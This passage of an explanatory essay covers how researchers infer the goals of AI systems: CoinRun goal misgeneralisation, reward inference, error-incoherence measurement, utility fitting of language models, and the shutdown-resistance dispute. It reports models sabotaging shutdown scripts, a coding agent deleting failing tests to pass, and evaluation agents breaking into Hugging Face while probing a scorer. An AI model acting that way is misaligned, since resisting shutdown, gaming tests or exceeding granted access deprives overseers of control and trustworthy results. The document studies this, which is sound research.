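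The right-hand column covers the case where the rules also carry over to new environments, as ROTE's programs partly did in a new grid. If one rule table works everywhere, the observer states its 200 bits only once, and ten environments with 97 decisions each are enough to justify the table. The argument therefore supports whichever description stays accurate when the environment changes, whether or not it includes a goal.

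These figures also assume that the goal and bias still predict only 5 per cent of decisions wrongly in the new environments. With 500 decisions in each of many environments, a description using the goal and bias takes more bits than new rule tables once its error rate passes about 12 per cent.

### Rewards learned in one environment

A goal can carry over to a new situation only if the observer has identified it correctly. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred rewards that still worked after large changes in how the environment responded to actions (the transition function), and their method did much better than earlier ones. But Skalse and Abate prove that such transfer is not guaranteed. For a wide class of behavioural models, a change in the transition function or the discount rate can mislead an observer, just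 as a wrong assumption about either can.

The walker, for example, could behave the same way whether the walk home from the bakery carries a penalty of 100 or none, because a larger reward at the bakery could offset the penalty. Suppose a tram now runs from the bakery to its house, and the fare carries a penalty of 3. The walker will still go home on foot if walking has no penalty, but will take the tram if the penalty for walking is 100. Its behaviour before the tram opened doesn't show which it will do.

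Observing the system in more than one environment helps identify its reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one environment determines the reward only partly, but two can be enough if they differ sufficiently. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then chooses the environment likely to reveal most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

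Perfect transfer is unrealistic with limited data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls a reward transferable if acting on it loses no more than a fixed amount of true reward in any of the environments considered. Biases in the demonstrator make this harder. Villin and colleagues' main guarantees assume the demonstrator is optimal apart from random variation of a known strength. For other demonstrators, their guarantees include an extra error that grows with how far the demonstrator falls short.

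### The agent that ran past the coin

Sometimes a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal its designers rewarded. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

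Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

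The agent may have wanted the coin but been bad at getting it. It may have wanted to reach the end of the level, or it may have followed a rule of moving right. All three accounts fit the training levels, but they predict different behaviour in two tests.

| Account | Coin in a random place | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin, with errors | Collects it clearly more often than an agent that ignores coins | No clear prediction |
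| Wants to reach the end wall | Collects it only by accident | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Moves right | Collects it only by accident | Keeps going |

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports training a similar agent and testing it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. The 59.13 per cent figure alone would make "it wants the coin" look like a useful description, because predicting success on every level would save about 1,200 bits compared with a plain list of the results.

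Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have attracted it weakly. A description that combines a strong tendency to go right with a slight attraction to the coin would fit both results.

The wall test is evidence against the view that the agent's goal was to reach the end. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The network also contains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. An observer who took these estimates as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. Examining a system's internals can therefore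 mislead an observer who picks the wrong component.

These tests don't separate "it wants to go right" from "it follows a rule of moving right". A level where reaching the right-hand end first requires a long detour to the left might do so, because a system that only followed the rule would get stuck. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device test, but in a simple grid instead of CoinRun. When the goal moved and the system still went to the old location, its path took 20 bits to describe as an agent's and 43 as a device's. For a system that had only memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 104 and 100. The test could therefore distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one that had lost its skills, though the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

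A simpler check is to score the agent on the goal it seems to be pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for agents that never received reward for that goal in training. A high score on the apparent goal and a low score on the intended one suggest that the agent is still competent.

In CoinRun, "it wants the coin" was a short and accurate description in training but failed when the coin was moved, while "it moves right" still worked. An observer who had seen only the training levels could not have known this from the agent's behaviour. Varying the coin's position in training changed the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level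 learned to find them anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues got a similar improvement without any rewards in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two images. After this choice and further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. In this case, one bit of information from a person was enough to supply the premise that the training data lacked.

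### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities across many agents. They trained 298 neural networks to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Two of the shapes were new to all the agents, and nothing in the training required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

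The agents' preferences were still mostly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that choices followed the Boltzmann formula. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.73 per cent of the time. A goal with random noise therefore described these agents well in situations they had never faced.

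The agents' goals usually extended beyond the object that had earned the reward. Agents tended to pursue other objects with the same shape or colour, and shape usually mattered more. Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the later training mostly strengthened the preference for that feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

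The feature that carries over to a new situation can depend on the experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in this case.

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. In their model, training on an object raises the value of its features at different rates, and can also raise or lower the value of other features. The model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Its improvement over random guessing was about 79 per cent of what was possible with separately fitted scores for every agent and object. A version that used only the last stage of training achieved 59 per cent. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the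 order had only a small overall effect.

The study covers one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. It also didn't include a predictor without goals, such as a rule that the agent approaches anything cross-shaped. The results show that a description as goals plus noise can carry over to new situations, but not that it predicts the agents better than such rules would.

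### How much past behaviour can guarantee

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which future decisions an observer can rule out for certain. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model.
- The model correctly predicts the results of every available decision in the training environment.
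- The observer knows those results too, including how much utility each one brings.

The observer still doesn't know what the system's model implies for a new environment. The observer can rule out a decision only if another decision is better under every model that fits the data.

Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. The system then has to treat people who all take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high.

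The other 60 per cent of patients had lower blood pressure in training, and the data don't show how they would respond if a drug raised it. The patients who already had high blood pressure add 0.4 to A's overall success rate and 0.2 to B's, which puts A ahead by 0.2. The others might all recover only with A or only with B, which could move the difference by 0.6 either way. The system's estimate could therefore favour A by as much as 0.8 or B by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

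The prediction becomes more certain if the new situation was common in training. With the same success rates among patients with high blood pressure, the observer could rule out B if these patients made up more than two thirds of the training group. Data from several environments can also narrow the range. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is.

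Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions. In the table, a positive number means that the system expects A to do better.

| What the observer assumes about the system | Possible difference between A and B |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs about training are correct and it pursues the known goal | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Its beliefs about training may be slightly wrong | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It pursues a related goal that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
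| It pursues a goal with an unknown relation to the known one | −1 to 1 |

Errors in choosing also make prediction harder. If the system can't reliably tell apart options of similar value, the observer can rule out B only if A is better by more than some margin under every possible model.

The bottom row resembles CoinRun for an observer who knows only that the coin earned the reward. Even without that uncertainty, the training levels never had a coin in the middle, so behaviour in them doesn't establish what the agent will do when there is one. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels would hardly narrow the bounds, yet it greatly changed what the agent did. The bounds allow for every model that fits the data, including models that training would rarely produce. Evidence about similar systems, such as Brown and Young's, can therefore support more precise predictions than the bounds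 do, but only if the new system learns in the same way.

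## Whether the errors of AI systems are systematic or random

When an AI system makes mistakes in a new situation, it matters whether they are systematic or random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, while systematic ones can push steadily towards an outcome that nobody intended. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He used "coherence" to mean roughly how well a single fixed goal explains an agent's behaviour, so the theory also predicts that goal descriptions will fit more capable systems less well.

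Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey, which he called a pilot. Five acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a clever plan can look incoherent to someone who doesn't understand it.

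Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, replied that the danger from a system depends more on its influence over its surroundings than on its coherence. Sohl-Dickstein's essay partly allows for this by treating a system's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. A system that uses 30 per cent of a capability of 100 is therefore six times as effective as one that uses 50 per cent of a capability of 10, despite being less coherent.

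### Splitting error into statistical bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = (statistical bias)² + variance

*Statistical bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply the formula to many models trained on different data, but here it describes repeated runs of one finished model. The researchers then calculated

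error-incoherence = total variance / total error

over a set of questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is 1 for A and 0 for the rest. A wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on both A and the chosen option.

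| Answers over many runs | Error | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C equally often | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the bottom row, the average answer is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Each differs from the correct value by 0.1, so the squared errors add up to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the formula, but squared errors showed similar trends.

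Error-incoherence scores don't match the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model that guesses blindly gets 0.5, one that is right nine times out of ten gets 0.9, and a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a statistical bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 0.99 but hardly ever errs. According to the post, there is no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

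One of the researchers behind the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researchers later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and explained that they meant the make-up of the errors, not their frequency. They argued that the measure was still relevant because, if nearly all of a model's remaining error is variance, its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies or over time.

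### The models and the tests

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

| Test | What the model did | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tried to fix 500 software faults | Passing every automated check |
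| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions on subjects such as being shut down | The option labelled as safe |

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. If the choice of examples changes a model's answer, the change counts as variance, even if that effect is systematic.

The method also assumes the answer key is correct. If the key were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would appear to have a large statistical bias.

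### Longer reasoning

The clearest result was that, in every model, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning, measured by how much the model wrote on average before answering. On SWE-bench, errors were also more incoherent on tasks that took more actions.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty may explain the trend. Lower accuracy alone would not explain it, because a model in the table that sometimes answers A and sometimes B has a *lower* error-incoherence the less often it picks A. The trend suggests that models tend to miss the same few easy questions every time but vary their answers to hard ones.

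To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Both halves contain the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this.

But the result doesn't show that long reasoning makes models erratic. A question may have only one option that a short argument makes plausible but several that longer arguments can support, and the extra variation would then come from the question. A model may also write more because it is unsure.

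Another experiment counts against the idea that long reasoning causes error-incoherence. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that allows a model to think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while statistical bias stayed the same. In the table, averaging ten answers from the model that splits evenly between A and B would cut its variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and its error-incoherence to 0.09. It would not help the model that always answers B. An agent also can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken,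 such as sending a payment.

### Larger models

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Statistical bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest questions.

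The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". But according to the LessWrong post, coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. A co-author of the paper replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since the survey and a test with small networks both had the opposite result. The survey deserves little weight, because it recorded opinions about AI models rather than their behaviour. In their revised blog post, the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

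Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the original data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The table illustrates how both results can be correct. If a model improves from 50 to 90 per cent right, with B as its only wrong answer, it becomes more consistent, as the chance that two runs disagree drops from 50 to 18 per cent. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

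### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a test in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote an *optimiser*, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and recorded 20,000 of its paths on a function of four variables. They then trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. After training, each network produced its own path from each of 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps each time.

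Statistical bias here is the distance from the average end point to the lowest point of the function, and variance is the scatter of the end points. Both fell as the networks got larger, but statistical bias fell much faster. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

The LessWrong post replies that the small networks' statistical bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal. This objection is convincing because all the training paths led towards the same lowest point, so the networks had no rival goal to learn. The test therefore can't show how quickly a system would give up a wrong goal it had learned.

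All the variance in this test came from differences between starting points, so it isn't noise in the usual sense either. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so one that started twice from the same point would make the same mistakes both times. An observer who studied how the starting points differed might find a rule behind the errors.

### From measured errors to future accidents

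Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than an AI's pursuit of goals nobody trained it to have. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

According to the LessWrong post, this conclusion goes far beyond what small models and standard tests can support. One of the authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The researchers still defended extrapolation, because trends in the total error of AI models have often continued from small systems to very large ones. That argument is stronger for the trend with length, which appeared in every model, than for the trend with size, which changed direction between groups of questions.

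Their prediction of accidents is also limited to systems whose developers rewarded the right thing. They divide statistical bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the objective was sound in their tests. Where it isn't, they worry that its flaw will come to dominate the error as models improve, because better training reduces the other parts of the error.

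Variance also groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent may forget an early instruction, fail to look up a fact it needs, or weigh the same considerations differently on each run. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help an agent that had forgotten it, but not one that hadn't looked up the fact.

Graham and colleagues add that answers can vary even when a model is coherent, because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. In one set of experiments, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks. Most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. In another set, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

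Whether errors are systematic or random matters most for the safety questions. Hägele and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a question about disconnection on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose it because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. The question had no neutral option, so the switching could mean confusion or indifference.

### Evidence from newer models

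Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The closest study to a replication is by Graham and colleagues, who tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each. Another model then grouped the answers into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold at the same time.

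On average, the models held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on narrow, mostly harmful material did much worse, and one trained to write insecure code held about 2.4. The study used questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, so the good scores don't prove that the newest models are coherent in general. The models also answered with reasoning off or low and had no long tasks to complete, so the study doesn't test the finding about length.

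Evidence from longer tasks gives some support to the original paper. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents able to solve a task often fail on another attempt, and that larger models are often less consistent. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) finds that the results of reasoning models vary between runs even when the models always choose the most likely next piece of text, so random sampling of words is not the main cause of this variation.

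In other tests, models mostly repeated the same errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, chance would almost never produce such a match. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when models answer a question wrongly more than once, they often choose the same wrong option, and that models designed for reasoning do this more.

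*MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, offers weaker evidence. Each question came with two versions of the documents. Models were between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when they had got the other wrong as when they had got it right. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to stable false beliefs, but differences in difficulty between questions could produce the same ratios. For example, a model with no false beliefs would have a ratio of about 8 if it failed at random half the time on a tenth of the questions and 2 per cent of the time on the rest.

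The share of systematic error seems to depend heavily on the task, so it isn't safe to assume that a new model's errors on a new task will be random, or that they will be systematic.

### Wrong goals and stable flaws

Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by statistical bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Under their definition, a consistent error may also come from a stable flaw in pursuing the right objective, though none of these papers draws that conclusion. The measurement can help to separate random errors from systematic ones, but it can't show which of these two causes produced a systematic error.

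In the colour-sequence example, a model that reports the same wrong colours in every run has a large statistical bias, but few people would say it wants to report them. A fault in how it processes images is a much better explanation. In the walker example, an observer who takes the short road as the target finds an error-incoherence of 0 on every evening when the bakery is open. The figure is the same whether the walker wants bread or wants to get home and gives in to temptation. More samples would make the figure more precise but would not show which account is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a complete policy fits both.

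High variance doesn't rule out a goal either. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that match no stable goal. But the model that answers A nine times out of ten is well described as aiming at the right answer with some noise, even though its errors serve no goal.

The measure also compares separate runs, so it can miss a goal that lasts for only one run. Suppose an agent picked a goal at random at the start of each run and pursued it competently to the end. Its results would vary widely and its errors would count as incoherent, but anyone dealing with a single run would face an agent with one consistent aim. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the errors within a run serve the same end. One of the paper's authors acknowledged that they had not studied this.

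## Inferring the goals of AI systems

An agent whose errors all serve one goal needs a different remedy from an agent that repeats a mistake out of habit. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes a test that the program keeps failing. The agent may aim for a high pass rate by any means. It may aim for a working program but decide too quickly that a failing test is out of date. Or it may have learned a routine of deleting failing tests whenever a request mentions tidying up.

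| Reading | If someone blocks deletion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a high pass rate | It looks for another way to raise the count | Change what training rewards, and guard every route to a high score |
| Bias: too quick to dismiss tests | It repairs the program or asks about the test | Give it better evidence about which tests are current |
| Habit: deletes tests when tidying | It tries again or moves on | Keep the block, or retrain it on that kind of request |

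If an AI system deletes things to reach a goal, a developer who sees only a habit will block deletion and leave the system other ways to reach that goal. Blocking deletion would be enough if it were just a habit, but a developer who wrongly infers a goal may retrain the whole system instead.

### Fitting utilities to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about its preferences and then fit a random-utility model to the answers, as economists do with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and had them answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, took repeated samples, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

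Their model assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one comparison to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A gap of one standard deviation gives 84 per cent. Apart from the shape of the noise, and the freedom to give some outcomes more noise than others, this is close to the Boltzmann formula for two options.

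Larger models had firmer preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger. Some of the values they report are alarming, such as a model ranking its own existence above human well-being.

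*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similarly good fits for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

At that accuracy, a utility fit is a compact description. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so a list of the choices takes up to 124,750 bits. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model needs 1,000 numbers, or 10,000 bits at ten bits each, and correcting a 5.6 per cent error rate would add about 39,000 more. The total is less than half the length of the list. But separate values for 500 outcomes don't predict what the AI system would choose if someone added another outcome, whereas a short goal such as "save as many lives as possible" would.

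The fit also describes choices between sentences, which may not carry over to anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the utilities and the behaviour. An auditor therefore can't determine what an agent will work for from the ranking alone.

### Wording, order and more than one ranking

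A language model's answer can depend on the wording of a question and on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues allow for the effect of order by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaging the answers. If a model always answers "A" to some pair, whichever outcome is listed as A, each outcome gets a 50 per cent share after averaging, and the fit gives them equal utility.

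This approach treats the model's tendency to answer "A" as noise around indifference, which is sensible, since few people would say that the model values the letter. But this is a normative assumption, and for this pair the utilities get half of the individual answers wrong, while the rule "say A" gets them all right. A forced choice also cannot record indifference directly, which is why adding a neutral option changed GPT-4o's answers about which country's citizens to save.

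*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. If the noise is the same for every outcome, choices must obey *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those shares. Every model in the study broke this rule to a significant extent on every dataset. The inconsistencies remained with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so variation in these can't explain them all.

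These violations are less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues' fit than they seem, because it allows the amount of noise to differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then chooses x over y 58 per cent of the time and y over z 92 per cent, but x over z only 65 per cent. These choices break the rule even though the ranking by mean utility never changes.

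The extra freedom also has a drawback, because a large variance can hide a pattern that an observer would want to know about. For example, a model might rank legal property rights for AIs high when the other option evokes fairness and low when it evokes safety. A utility fit would give one middling value with a lot of noise, whereas a description with two rankings could predict which ranking applies.

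Models' numerical answers are inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £30 for a jacket and £20 for a bag, they should pay £10 to exchange the bag for the jacket. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. But the questions were about somebody else's preferences, so the result is evidence about how consistently models judge value and provides little evidence about what they value themselves.

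### Recovering a training reward

When researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model they have trained, they can check the inferred reward against the one they used. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with a reward for avoiding toxic language, then searched for a reward function that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained models above toxic outputs from the same models before that training.

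The recovered reward functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. They also worked as training signals. On one test, the smaller model's toxicity ratio was 0.056 before any reward training, 0.042 after training on the original reward and 0.041 after training on the recovered one.

But the method did not single out one reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the fitted reward function after each of 60 rounds and compared eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones.

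Such differences can matter if a model is allowed to stay silent. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for a clean answer and −10 for a toxic one, another gives 10 and −1, and both give 0 for silence. Under both, a clean answer scores 11 points more than a toxic one. But an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being toxic scores −1.2 on average under the first function and 7.8 under the second, so a model maximising the first would stay silent and a model maximising the second would answer.

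Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. That helps someone training a new model, but not an auditor who wants to know how the existing model would make the trade-off. The researchers also knew much of the answer in advance, since they knew that the reward concerned toxicity and sorted the examples accordingly.

A newer method needs only samples from a model before and after reward training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that training produced the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the earlier model. The reward for a response τ to a prompt x is then

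R(x, τ) = β × log(P_after(τ | x) / P_before(τ | x)) + a constant for each prompt

where β sets how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour. (A larger β here means that reward had less influence, the opposite of its role in the Boltzmann formula.) If training raised the probability of one answer from 20 to 60 per cent and cut another from 20 to 10 per cent, the reward for the first is higher by β × (log 3 + log 2), or about 1.8β.

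Beigi and colleagues avoid calculating these probabilities by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from among responses by the earlier model. They use the network's scores as the reward. In tests with five known reward functions, the recovered scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, where 50 per cent would mean that a judge had no preference.

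The recovered reward accurately describes what changed in training, but it leaves out whatever the model already tended to do. If the earlier model favoured long answers and training did not change that, the reward will be no higher for long answers. The method also assumes that training succeeded, so an accidental habit that training introduced will look like something the model had a reason to do.

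Beigi and colleagues accept that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They need roughly 100 to 500 examples labelled as exploits to separate the parts of the reward that reflect real quality from those that reflect exploits, such as padding an answer because longer answers score better. Those labels supply a normative assumption that the models' outputs don't contain.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward might not match the goal a model pursues. Langosco and colleagues knew that their CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but the agent still ran past the coin when they moved it.

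### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Models sabotaged the shutdown script, in some runs even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes the results, which many commentators took as a sign of self-preservation.

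Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The agents had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not do both. When the prompt gave the shutdown priority, the sabotage almost disappeared.

An agent with a strong drive to keep running would have had a reason to resist under either prompt, so this is good evidence against such a drive. It is weaker evidence against a mild one. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to staying switched on and 5 to following a clear instruction. If its instructions conflict, obedience may give it no reason to prefer either course, so it acts on its mild preference for staying on. Once the instructions are clear, it complies, although that preference hasn't changed.

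Palisade later reported that ambiguity could not fully explain the resistance, and that agents resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. This fits self-preservation, but an agent that cares only about the task would also have a reason to resist, because it can't finish its problems if it never runs again. Shutting agents down after the last problem would separate these explanations, because an agent that wanted only to finish would no longer have a reason to interfere.

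The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause is ambiguity, developers can write clearer instructions and train models to prioritise shutdown whenever instructions conflict. If the agents put finishing their tasks above almost everything else, developers need to change how training rewards completion. If the agents have a drive to survive, neither change would reliably remove it.

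Investigators faced a similar question after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It concluded in August that their main goal seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Written reasoning gives investigators more evidence than actions alone, but it is still part of the agents' output, so investigators have to assume that it reflects what caused the agents' behaviour.

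### A key that opens nothing

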